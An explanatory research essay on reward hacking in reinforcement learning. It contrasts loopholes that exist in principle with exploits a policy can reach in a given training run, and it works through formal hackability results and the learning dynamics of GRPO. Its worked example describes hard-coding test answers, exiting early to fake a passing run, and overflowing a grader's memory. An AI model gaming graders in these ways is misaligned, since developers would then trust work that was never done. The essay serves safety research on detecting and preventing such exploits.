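# Reward exploits that exist in principle and reward exploits a policy can reach

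## What a reward exploit is, and why some are never found

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers of large language models use it to teach mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with the known one or run a program against tests. A well-known failure of the method is reward hacking, in which the system learns to collect reward without doing the task as intended. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trace reward hacking to imperfections or loopholes in the reward signal.

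A loophole is a flaw in the training set-up. An exploit, or reward hack, is a behaviour that uses the loophole to earn reward without doing the intended task. A set-up can contain a loophole for the whole of training without the system ever using it.

### Policies, rollouts and two kinds of reward

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, as Lambert does in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Mathematically, a policy is a probability distribution. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response or, when the model works in many steps by editing files and running commands, to every possible sequence of actions. The same prompt can produce different responses because each is a separate draw from this distribution. A rollout is one draw, from the prompt to the end of the attempt. The policy's propensity for an exploit is the share of its rollouts that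 show that exploit.

The prompts, tools and grader together make up the environment. The grader has to produce a number, but what the designers want is seldom a number, so they measure something close to it. Training uses this measurement, called the proxy reward, while the true reward measures what the designers wanted. For a programming task, the true reward would be high for a correct program, while the proxy might be high for any program that passes five tests. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a pair of rewards hackable when the proxy ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way round. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives an earlier example, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn the reward by closing its eyes.

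Some exploits satisfy the scoring rule as written, while others get around limits that the designers thought were fixed, for instance by tampering with the grader. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to sort its collection of surprising AI behaviour. Both kinds count as exploits here because the policy is rewarded without doing the task.

### How training strengthens a behaviour

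The training loop samples rollouts from the policy, scores them, compares the scores and updates the policy, and then it starts again with the updated policy. One pass through the loop is a training step. A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In GRPO the policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer competes with the others in its group. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

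advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose one answer in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the other seven earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. The update makes the policy more likely to produce the successful answer and less likely to produce the failures. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, a weakness of GRPO that *RePO* (2025) points out. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes the same problem when the sampled answers are too similar.

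The formula doesn't account for whether an answer was honest. A correct program and a cheat that fools the grader get the same reward and, within one group, the same advantage. The formula also has no term for answers the policy never produced. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) builds its account on this point: training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy samples it and the grader rewards it.

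Training that makes one response more likely also changes the probability of similar responses, because all of a model's responses depend on the same parameters. A policy that has learned one way of cheating on tests may therefore become more likely to cheat in related ways that it had never sampled. Even so, the change has to start from a response that the policy produced and the grader scored.

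### An exploit that training found

The standard historical example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most players think the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a high score would correspond to finishing the race.

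The agent that OpenAI trained scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race. It circled in a secluded lagoon, knocking down the same three targets and timing its laps to return just as they reappeared. It also caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way along the track.

Here the game score was the proxy reward, and the true reward would have measured how well the boat raced. The loophole came from where the targets were placed, so it existed before any agent played the game. Human players could use the same lagoon but scored less. OpenAI also suggested a remedy that didn't require changing the game. An algorithm that learned by imitating people would complete the course, it said, because the vast majority of people would try to. The lagoon would still be worth more points than the race, but a policy trained this way would be unlikely to go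 near it.

The lagoon was probably also easy to find by chance. Each target gives points at once, so a boat that wanders in and hits one target twice has already gained something, and training can build the full circuit out of such small gains. This route is a guess, because OpenAI described the final behaviour but not the steps that led to it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions another exploit, in which an agent could in principle execute arbitrary code from within Super Mario, and this would presumably let it set its own score. But the trick takes a long and exact series of button presses, and completing only half of it presumably earns nothing.

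### One task, three loopholes

Suppose a developer trains a language model to repair faulty Python functions. Each task contains a description of what the function should do, the broken code, and a file of five tests that the model can read. After the model edits the code, the grader runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if the run ends without an error and 0 otherwise. Every task uses this grader, which has three loopholes.

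- **Hard-coding.** The grader runs only the five tests that the model can see. A function that looks up the five expected answers and returns them will pass, though it is useless for any other input. The policy writes such a function in 1 of 50 rollouts.
- **Early exit.** The grader checks the exit code, a number that a program passes to the operating system when it stops, with zero meaning "no error". A line at the top of the file that stops the program with code zero earns the full reward before any test has run. The policy knows the command, but it puts the command there in only 1 of 100,000 rollouts.
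- **Memory bug.** The part of the grader that records the score has a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets overlong input spill into neighbouring memory. A carefully built output could overwrite the score. Building one takes a skill in low-level software attacks that this policy does not have.

A patient security reviewer would list all three. Each is an exploit in principle, meaning that some possible policy could carry it out in this environment, however unlikely the current policy is to do so.

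How often a training run attempts these exploits depends on how many rollouts it contains. Lyu and colleagues used runs of 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 samples per prompt, or 76,800 rollouts, which is realistic for a short run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer run of 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts. If the invented policy did not change during training, the expected number of attempts at each exploit would be as follows.

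| Exploit | Propensity | Attempts in 76,800 rollouts | Attempts in 5.3 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding | 1 in 50 | 1,536 | about 106,000 |
| Early exit | 1 in 100,000 | 0.77 | about 53 |
| Memory bug | effectively zero | 0 | 0 |

The short run can reinforce hard-coding. About five hard-coding attempts occur in the first step. Each earns the full reward, and those on tasks the policy usually fails get a large advantage. The policy then hard-codes more often, so the real total would soon exceed the figure in the table.

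Nearly half of all short runs would contain no attempts at early exit, and most of the others would contain only one or two. One or two small updates toward the exploit, among tens of thousands of rollouts, are unlikely to make the policy learn it. In the longer run, early exit appears about once every 200 steps. Whether the policy learns it from so few successes depends on how much each one changes the policy, but the possibility is no longer remote, even though the grader is the same. The memory bug stays out of reach in both runs.

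An exploit is reachable if a given policy produces it often enough for training to sample and reinforce it within a stated budget. In 76,800 rollouts, this policy can reach hard-coding but, for practical purposes, not early exit. Reachability therefore depends on the policy and the budget, while whether an exploit exists in principle depends only on the environment.

### Why an exploit goes unfound

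The memory bug goes unfound because the policy has almost no chance of carrying it out. A language model builds its response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and ordinary sampling leaves every token some chance of coming next, so a working attack always has some probability. But if the attack needs 200 exact tokens and the policy has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one right, the whole sequence would come up once in 10<sup>200</sup> attempts, far more than any training run could make.

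Early exit goes unfound for a different reason: the policy can do it but almost never tries. We can distinguish the two cases by describing the loophole to the model and asking for code that uses it. The invented model would immediately produce the early exit, which takes only one line, but would fail at the memory attack however clearly the request explained it. A low propensity of this kind can change without the model learning anything new.

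A policy may also try an exploit without training reinforcing it. One reason is that the grader may reject most attempts. The fraction it accepts as correct is its false-positive rate for that exploit. This rate tends to be close to 0 or 1 for a mechanical check like the exit code, but it can fall anywhere between when another language model does the grading. If the rate is exactly zero, the cheat is not an exploit in the sense used here. In GRPO, even a cheat that receives full reward may not be reinforced. If the policy solves an easy task honestly in seven rollouts and hard-codes the answers in the eighth, all eight receive a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the hard-coding is not reinforced. On a hard task where the other seven rollouts fail, the same hard-coded answer would have an advantage of 2.6.

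A developer cannot tell these situations apart from the training log alone, because in each of them the log shows no sign of the exploit spreading. If the policy lacked a necessary skill, that protection ends once the developer trains a more capable model in the same environment. If the policy had the skill but rarely tried the behavior, the protection ends when the run gets longer or the policy starts with different habits. If the reward was the obstacle, a new grader or harder tasks may be enough to remove it.

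### The two questions

The first question this raises is which exploits training will find, given an environment, a policy and a training budget. Deng and colleagues address a version of this question by asking whether and when hacking will come to dominate a run, as well as whether the model can hack at all. An answer before training starts would let developers fix the loopholes that matter for that run.

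Calling an environment "exploit-free" can mean two things. On the strict reading, no possible policy could earn proxy reward at the expense of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues use this reading, without assuming anything about how training moves from one policy to the next, and hardly any useful reward meets the standard. On the looser reading, the environment has no reachable exploits, which depends on the policy and the training budget as well as the environment. Suppose the developer in the invented case adds hidden tests, so that hard-coding no longer earns reward, but leaves the other two loopholes open. The environment is now close to exploit-free in the looser sense for a short run with the same policy. That is doubtful for a run of five million rollouts, and probably false for a model skilled in software attacks.

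## Exploits counted over every possible policy

Whether an environment is exploit-free on the strict reading depends on which policies count as possible. Researchers have proved results for several sets of policies, ranging from all policies to only two.

### Comparing policies in pairs

A policy's return is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. For Skalse and colleagues, the proxy reward and the true reward in a given environment are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, A and B, such that

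proxy return of B > proxy return of A, and true return of B < true return of A

If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable on it. Rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons if they are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. The open question was whether any other pair of rewards could be unhackable.

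The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about the rooms equally, so the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, which makes eight policies. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. These rewards are hackable because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

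Now suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores only the kitchen. A policy with a higher proxy reward must clean at least one more of the rewarded rooms. At worst it leaves the kitchen dirty when the other policy cleaned it, so the true reward may stay the same but cannot fall. The proxy is therefore unhackable even though it is incomplete. However, a small change in the rooms' true values can make a proxy hackable. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

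All of this assumes that each policy either always cleans a given room or never does. Now suppose the robot can choose at random, and the proxy again ignores only the kitchen. Policy A always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, for an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true reward of 1.5. Policy B never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 60 percent of the time, for an expected reward of 0.6 on both. Moving from A to B raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.9. The house and both reward functions are unchanged, but the larger set of policies makes the rewards hackable.

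### Why large sets always contain a bad pair

The same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are hackable on the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may act at random) unless the rewards are equivalent or one is trivial.

The proof represents each policy as a point in space. The point's coordinates are counts of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits given less weight. The policy's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. A reward therefore acts as a direction in the space, and a policy's return measures how far along that direction it lies. If two rewards point in different directions, some step goes forward along one and backward along the other. In the cleaning example, that step was cleaning the attic a little more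 and the kitchen not at all.

The step must also end at a policy in the set. It can if the set has volume, meaning that the set contains some policy for which every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The set of all stochastic policies has volume. So do the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best return and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so restricting attention to either one does not rule out such a step.

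The theorem counts rewards as hackable even if the two policies differ by only a billionth of a point of true reward. It also doesn't strictly apply to language models. For a language model, each possible text so far is a separate state, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10<sup>15</sup> texts of three tokens. A network with a trillion parameters cannot set its probabilities independently in all those states, so the policies it can represent have no volume in the space of all policies. An infinite set of policies without volume may or may not allow hacking, and Skalse and colleagues give an example of each. In practice, a model that can hard-code test answers is enough to provide two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order.

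### Small sets, and a correction

The result is more hopeful for a finite set of policies. For any true reward, Skalse and colleagues find an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They gradually turn the direction of the true reward towards its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, so a proxy taken at the first tie loses a distinction between policies without reversing any. The result covers the set of all deterministic policies, which is finite in these environments.

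A designer can't do much with this guarantee, because the proxy may be almost a copy of the true reward, and constructing it this way requires already knowing the true reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) also adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, any proxy either keeps the whole ranking, reverses it or ties everything, so the only unhackable proxies are those that keep the ranking or tie everything. The correction is minor, but it matters for very small sets of policies, since two points always lie on a line. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the best one according to the proxy and a reference policy. The rewards are then unhackable unless they rank those two in opposite orders. This standard is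 far easier to meet, but it leaves out every other policy that training might pass through or stop at.

### Exploiting a flawed simulation

A policy can also go wrong when the reward is correct but the training environment is inaccurate. Some developers train policies inside a world model, a learned simulation that predicts what will follow each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the pairwise definition to this case. A world model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that rank in one order in the simulation and in the opposite order in the real environment.

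If a set of policies has volume, every world model is exploitable on it unless the model ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or the return is constant across the policies in either the simulation or reality. The proof for rewards doesn't carry over, because a policy's return does not depend linearly on the simulation. The new proof instead compares, at each policy, the change to the action probabilities that raises the simulated return fastest with the change that raises the real return fastest. If these directions differ at even one policy inside the volume, a small step will raise one return and lower the other. If they agree everywhere, the two returns must rank all the policies identically. The same argument works for two rewards in one environment, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues is a special case.

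The hopeful result for finite sets does not carry over here. The paper's counterexample is a task with three policies and no interesting unexploitable pair of simulations. This is less alarming than it sounds, because every possible simulation in that task ranks the three policies in the same order, so none of the simulations is exploitable.

To get a positive result, the paper ignores small disagreements. It chooses a tolerance, ε, and counts a pair of policies only if one is better in reality by more than ε and the other is better in the simulation by more than ε. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulation and reality give to any set of outcomes of a single action. The planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. No set of policies contains a pair that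 counts if the horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] ÷ 2

This safe horizon is 11 steps when ε = 1 and δ = 0.01. Making the simulation a hundred times more accurate, so that δ = 0.0001, extends the horizon only to 101 steps. A simpler rule, √(ε/δ), gives 10 and 100. No better guarantee is possible in general, but in particular cases the formula's upper limit can be far above the actual disagreement. In the paper's two exploitable examples, which have a horizon of 10, the largest disagreements were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula's limits were 8.79 and 8.52.

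A short horizon limits the harm from wrong predictions about what happens next, but it does not protect against a faulty grader. When a policy gives one answer and is scored immediately, a simulation has no later steps to get wrong, yet a hard-coded answer still earns the reward.

### Judging a policy against a reference

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to work for some behaviour they have in mind. The paper's definition of reward hacking therefore starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy.

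The correlation condition excludes rewards that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward, even though training on that would certainly lower the true return. The base policy's true return sets the threshold for hacking, so a mediocre result above it doesn't count.

One test uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But a policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so cars on the highway moved freely while those on the ramps stopped completely. The median true return fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

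The definition leads to a bound on how much harm training can do. Let r be the correlation, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It is the ratio of how often the new policy visits each state and action to how often the base policy did, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus one. χ² is large when the new policy often does something the base policy did rarely. The bound requires that the new policy do nothing the base policy never did.

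Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1.44, the true gain is at least 0.35. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the true return may still have risen, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method by subtracting a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy return. In the traffic simulator, this gave a true return of −1,150, about twice as good as the base policy's. Across five environments, training without a penalty always did worse than the base policy, while training with the χ² penalty could beat it in all five. These results use the best penalty strength in each case, and a developer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

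The penalty covers the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a diabetes treatment simulator, a policy chose nearly the same insulin doses as the base policy but still pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range, because small differences in dose accumulated. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing states as well as actions makes no difference.

In the Python-repair example, the proxy and the true reward can be highly correlated even though the grader has three loopholes. If the model solves 30 percent of the tasks honestly and hard-codes the answers in another 2 percent, the correlation is about 0.95. Early exit, at 1 in 100,000 rollouts, barely changes that figure, and the memory bug doesn't change it at all. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend the method to the worst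 true reward consistent with a given correlation. They find that the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be where the reference policy never goes.

If training raised hard-coding from 2 percent of rollouts to half of them, the χ² divergence would be at least about 12. If it raised early exit to half of rollouts, the divergence would be at least about 25,000. A penalty based on χ² therefore restrains early exit much more than hard-coding, although hard-coding is the exploit that this policy can reach.

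The threshold can also miss exploits. Suppose training raises the share of tasks the policy solves honestly from 30 to 50 percent, and the policy hard-codes the answers to the rest. Half of the rollouts are exploits, but by this definition no reward hacking has occurred, because the true return has gone up.

### The missing probability

None of these definitions measures how likely training is to produce the bad policy. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a single bad pair anywhere in the set makes the rewards hackable. In the Python example, the memory bug alone would be enough, even if the model had no chance of using it.

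The definition even counts pairs of policies that nobody would worry about. For example, a dishwashing robot might somehow solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty. Its true return would be enormous and its proxy return zero, so switching to ordinary dishwashing would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. Skalse and colleagues use this case to criticise their own definition, writing that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest that later work should weight bad pairs by the probability of encountering them during training.

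The safe horizon limits the size of a disagreement for every policy, so it doesn't take probability into account. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues comes closer to doing so, because χ² depends on how often the base policy does each thing. But a developer can compute χ² only for a policy that already exists, so it measures how far training has moved the policy and doesn't predict which policy training will produce.

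Distance from the base policy does not measure danger by itself either. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows this with three possible outputs, all worthless by the true reward. The proxy gives 1 to the second output and 0 to the others. The base policy produces each output a third of the time, so its proxy return is one third. One alternative policy produces the first output 70 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly, which takes it far from the base policy and lowers its proxy return to 0.15. Another produces the second output 40 percent of the time. It moves only about a twentieth as far on a standard measure of divergence, but its proxy return rises to 0.4 with no gain in true reward.

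Wahi also distinguishes the policies a method can represent from those a particular training procedure will find. Adding policies to a set can never reduce the largest gap between proxy and true return, but a search through the larger set may still miss the policy with that gap. A definition that accounted for this difference would have to specify a starting policy and a training budget.

### Why exploits are hard to count

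The formal definitions concern whether a bad pair exists and give no way to count exploits. Counting bad pairs would be pointless over the set of all stochastic policies, because one bad pair has infinitely many others close to it. Listing exploits therefore requires grouping behaviours into kinds, and researchers group them very differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses four levels. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, use 54 categories for 517 attempts at programming tasks.

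Even with the categories fixed, the total depends on what is counted. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) prompted AI agents to cheat on command-line tasks and confirmed 3,632 cheating attempts in 331 environments. They sorted the attempts into 11 overlapping categories, whose counts add up to 6,447. The total could therefore be given as 11, 331, 3,632 or 6,447. *BenchShield* (2026) finds 419 separate episodes of reward hacking in 314 of the 456 runs it examines.

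Analysts can also make the categories exclusive, but this requires another arbitrary choice. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) records which of its six categories a run triggers, then assigns a primary category by a fixed order of precedence. A different order would change the totals for the primary categories even if the agents did exactly the same things. *RH-Detect* (2026) merges labels from several datasets and combines two *Terminal Wrench* categories, replacing system programs and tampering with shared data, into one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore seems right to advise researchers to state their unit of analysis and not pool different mechanisms into a single rate.

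Software security has a more practical convention. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, written for a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, count flaws separately if they can be fixed independently. By that test, hard-coding in the Python example is one exploit however the model writes it, because hidden tests would stop both a table of answers and a chain of "if" statements. Early exit is less clear, because the count depends on which repair the developer has in mind. A grader that requires a report of five passed tests would stop every simple version, while a filter that bans one exit command would leave the others working.

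*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how testers can use ecologists' methods for estimating unseen species, though they must first decide what counts as a species. Estimates of how many exploits remain undiscovered likewise depend on what counts as a distinct exploit.

The way exploits are grouped can affect whether they look reachable. Suppose the Python model can end a test run early in eleven ways and uses each in 1 of 100,000 rollouts. In a short run of 76,800 rollouts, each would appear 0.77 times on average, so a developer who lists them separately might dismiss them all. Together they would appear about eight times. Whether they affect training like eight successes of one exploit or like isolated successes of different ones depends on how much rewarding one variant makes the others more likely, which a developer cannot determine from the grader's code.

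## How a rare exploit gets sampled and reinforced

Rewarding one variant of an exploit can make other variants more likely, but the policy must first produce a variant that the grader accepts. A rollout containing such a variant is a hit, and p is the share of rollouts that are hits. If the grader always accepts the exploit, p is the policy's propensity for it. When p is very small, training may end before the first hit, or after a few hits that have barely changed the policy.

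### The wait for a first hit

One rollout misses with probability 1 − p, so n independent rollouts all miss with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose each rollout has a one in a million chance of hitting the exploit. A run of 76,800 rollouts then has about a 7 percent chance of at least one hit. A hit is nearly certain in a run of 19.3 million rollouts, where the chance of missing every time is about four in a billion. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes training small language models for 1,000 steps with 4,096 rollouts per step. A run of that size, about 4.1 million rollouts, would have a 98 percent chance of a hit.

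As a rule of thumb, an even chance of a hit takes about 0.7/p rollouts, and a 95 percent chance about 3/p. Many short runs can't replace one long run. Fifty runs of 76,800 rollouts also have about a 98 percent chance of containing a hit, but each run starts from the original policy, so a hit in one doesn't change p in the others.

The formula treats p as fixed. In practice p changes even before the first hit, because learning the honest task also changes the policy's other behavior. The expected number of hits is then the sum of p over all the rollouts. Suppose p drops to a tenth of its starting value after the first tenth of the run of 4.1 million rollouts. The expected number of hits falls from 4.1 to about 0.8, and the chance of at least one hit falls from 98 to 54 percent. If p rose instead, both would increase.

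An exploit that takes ten decisions in a row, each with a one-in-four chance of being right, has a probability p of about one in a million of being sampled. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses a chain of this kind in which only the last state gives a reward. The training signal shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain, even if the algorithm calculates it exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

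### How fast the hit rate grows

A model with only two actions shows what hits do to p. The policy takes the exploit with probability p and otherwise makes an honest attempt. Many policies, including language models, give each option a score called a logit and turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. With two options, only the difference between the logits counts, and it equals the log-odds of the exploit:

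z = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

This is −6.9 when p is 0.1 percent, −4.6 when p is 1 percent and 0 when p is 50 percent.

Let Δ be the extra reward that the exploit earns compared with an average honest attempt, so that the expected reward is the honest reward plus pΔ. Raising z by a small amount raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount, and the expected reward by Δp(1 − p) times that amount. The plain policy gradient, the simplest update in this family, changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the expected reward:

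rate of change of z = ηΔ × p(1 − p)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. When p is small, the rate is nearly proportional to p, because updates reinforce the exploit only when the policy samples it. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* gives the general form for softmax policies, in which the gradient with respect to each action's logit is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage.

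We can solve this equation for the time the exploit takes to reach half of all rollouts. If the starting odds against it are k to 1, the answer is

(k + 2 ln k − 1/k) ÷ ηΔ

An exploit that starts with a probability of 1 percent takes 108 units of time, where one unit is 1/(ηΔ). An exploit that starts at 0.1 percent takes 1,013 units. The time is roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability.

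As p rises from 0.1 to 50 percent, it takes half of the total time to reach 0.2 percent and 89 percent of it to reach 1 percent. The rise from 1 to 50 percent takes the remaining 11 percent. A developer who plots the frequency of the exploit would see a long flat line and then a sudden rise, although nothing about the training changed at that point.

The natural gradient is a different update, which corrects for how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each parameter. In the two-action model this sensitivity, known as the Fisher information, equals p(1 − p). Dividing the plain update by it cancels the factor that held the rare exploit back:

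rate of change of z = ηΔ

The log-odds now rise at a constant rate, and the time to reach 50 percent is ln k ÷ ηΔ. That is 4.6/(ηΔ) from a start of 1 percent and 6.9/(ηΔ) from 0.1 percent. The time scales as log(1/p), so the exploit that starts ten times rarer takes only 1.5 times as long. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that, for any number of actions, the natural gradient adds to each logit an amount proportional to the action's advantage, however unlikely the action is.

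### Where GRPO falls

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which puts it between the other two. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives GRPO's behaviour for two kinds of answer, one earning a reward of 1 and the other 0. If the rewarded kind has probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), the log-odds rise at a rate proportional to it, and the time to take off scales as 1/√p. The paper is about correct and incorrect answers, but its equations depend only on which answers earn reward, so they also apply when an exploit takes the place of the correct answer on tasks where honest attempts fail.

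That derivation replaces the group's average and standard deviation with their long-run values, as if the group were very large. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) gives an exact formula for the average update in a group of any size. The formula implies that the 1/√p law fails when hits are much rarer than one per group. Nearly every hit is then alone in its group, and in a group of eight a lone hit always has an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, whether p is one in a thousand or one in a million. In this range, GRPO is a plain policy gradient running about 2.6 times faster, and the time again scales as 1/p.

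The table gives the time to reach 50 percent, in units of 1/η, if the exploit earns 1 and honest attempts earn 0. The learning rate η means something different for each method, so the times are comparable only within a row.

| Update | Start at 1% | Start at 0.1% | Start at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 108 | 1,013 | about 1,000,000 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 44 | 387 | about 378,000 |
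| GRPO, very large groups | 20 | 63 | 2,000 |
| Natural gradient | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

The natural gradient would be far less dangerous in practice than the last row suggests. All of these rates are averages that assume the algorithm knows the advantage of every action, including those the policy has never tried. An algorithm that learns from samples gets no information about an exploit until it first samples it. For an exploit with a probability of one in a million, the sampled natural gradient would produce the same constant average rate by giving no direct push in 999,999 cases and a push a million times larger than the average in the remaining one. The wait for that one case still scales as 1/p.

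The same trade-off appears in rejection sampling, which keeps only the rewarded answers and trains the model to imitate them. Davis and Recht show that if the algorithm keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of rewarded answers, it follows the gradient of log p, whereas the plain policy gradient method follows the gradient of p. The log-odds of a rare exploit then rise at a nearly constant rate per update. But each rewarded answer takes 1/p rollouts on average, so each update needs more rollouts when the exploit is rarer.

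### Rival behaviours

With more than two actions, a rare exploit competes with every other action that earns reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting points for a policy with three actions. Starting with 5 percent on the best action, 1 percent on another and 94 percent on the third, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 iterations. With 1 percent on the best action and 5 percent on the other, it improved far more slowly. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, ran the plain policy gradient from this second start with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The second-best action began five times as common as the best one and earned nearly as much, so the policy moved towards it first and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

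For a rare exploit, the second-best action could be an honest solution that usually works or a more common exploit. If both actions earn exactly the same reward, the rare exploit may never catch up. In the model of Rad and colleagues, when several behaviours earn full reward, the policy ends up with whichever was most likely at the start. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that under mild assumptions GRPO raises the total probability of rewarded outputs above its level in the reference model. Those outputs include accepted cheats as well as correct answers, and the proof does not establish which of them will account for the increase.

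Mei and Osband propose an update that gives more weight to actions that are both better than average and surprising. In its limiting form, it ignores every action that did worse than average. They prove that the time to escape from a dominant inferior action is logarithmic in the starting ratio of that action's probability to the best action's. But the bound also divides by the combined probability of all the actions except the dominant one. With only two actions, this is just the exploit's probability p, so the bound grows at least as fast as 1/p. The method stops worse actions from helping the dominant one stay dominant, but it doesn't make a rare exploit common in logarithmic time when that exploit is the only alternative.

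Two further results suggest that slow starts are a property of softmax policies in general. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, study one-step choice problems in which the policy learns from one sampled action at a time. They construct a case where the policy makes almost no progress towards the best action for a time inversely proportional to that action's starting probability. Their simulations with ten actions show long plateaus even when the best action starts at 3 or 2 percent. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, prove that convergence can take exponential time in tasks with many steps, even with exact gradients and a favourable starting policy.

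### Why a hit needs worse rollouts beside it

If m of the eight rollouts in a GRPO group earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, each success has an advantage of √((8 − m)/m). This advantage falls from 2.6 for a lone success to 1 when half the group succeeds, and to 0 when all eight do.

When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the update would average to zero even if the algorithm didn't subtract the mean reward. Suppose it instead pushed up every rollout that earned 1, and all eight in a group did. It would push up each behaviour in proportion to how often the policy samples it. Because probabilities must add up to one, these pushes cancel on average and leave only random noise. Rewards can favour one behaviour over another only when they differ between behaviours.

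An exploit grows much faster when a policy solves the task honestly 10 percent of the time than when it does so 90 percent of the time. In the first case, 48 percent of hits on the exploit are the only success in their group of eight rollouts. In the second, the policy learns nothing from 48 percent of hits because the other seven rollouts all succeed too.

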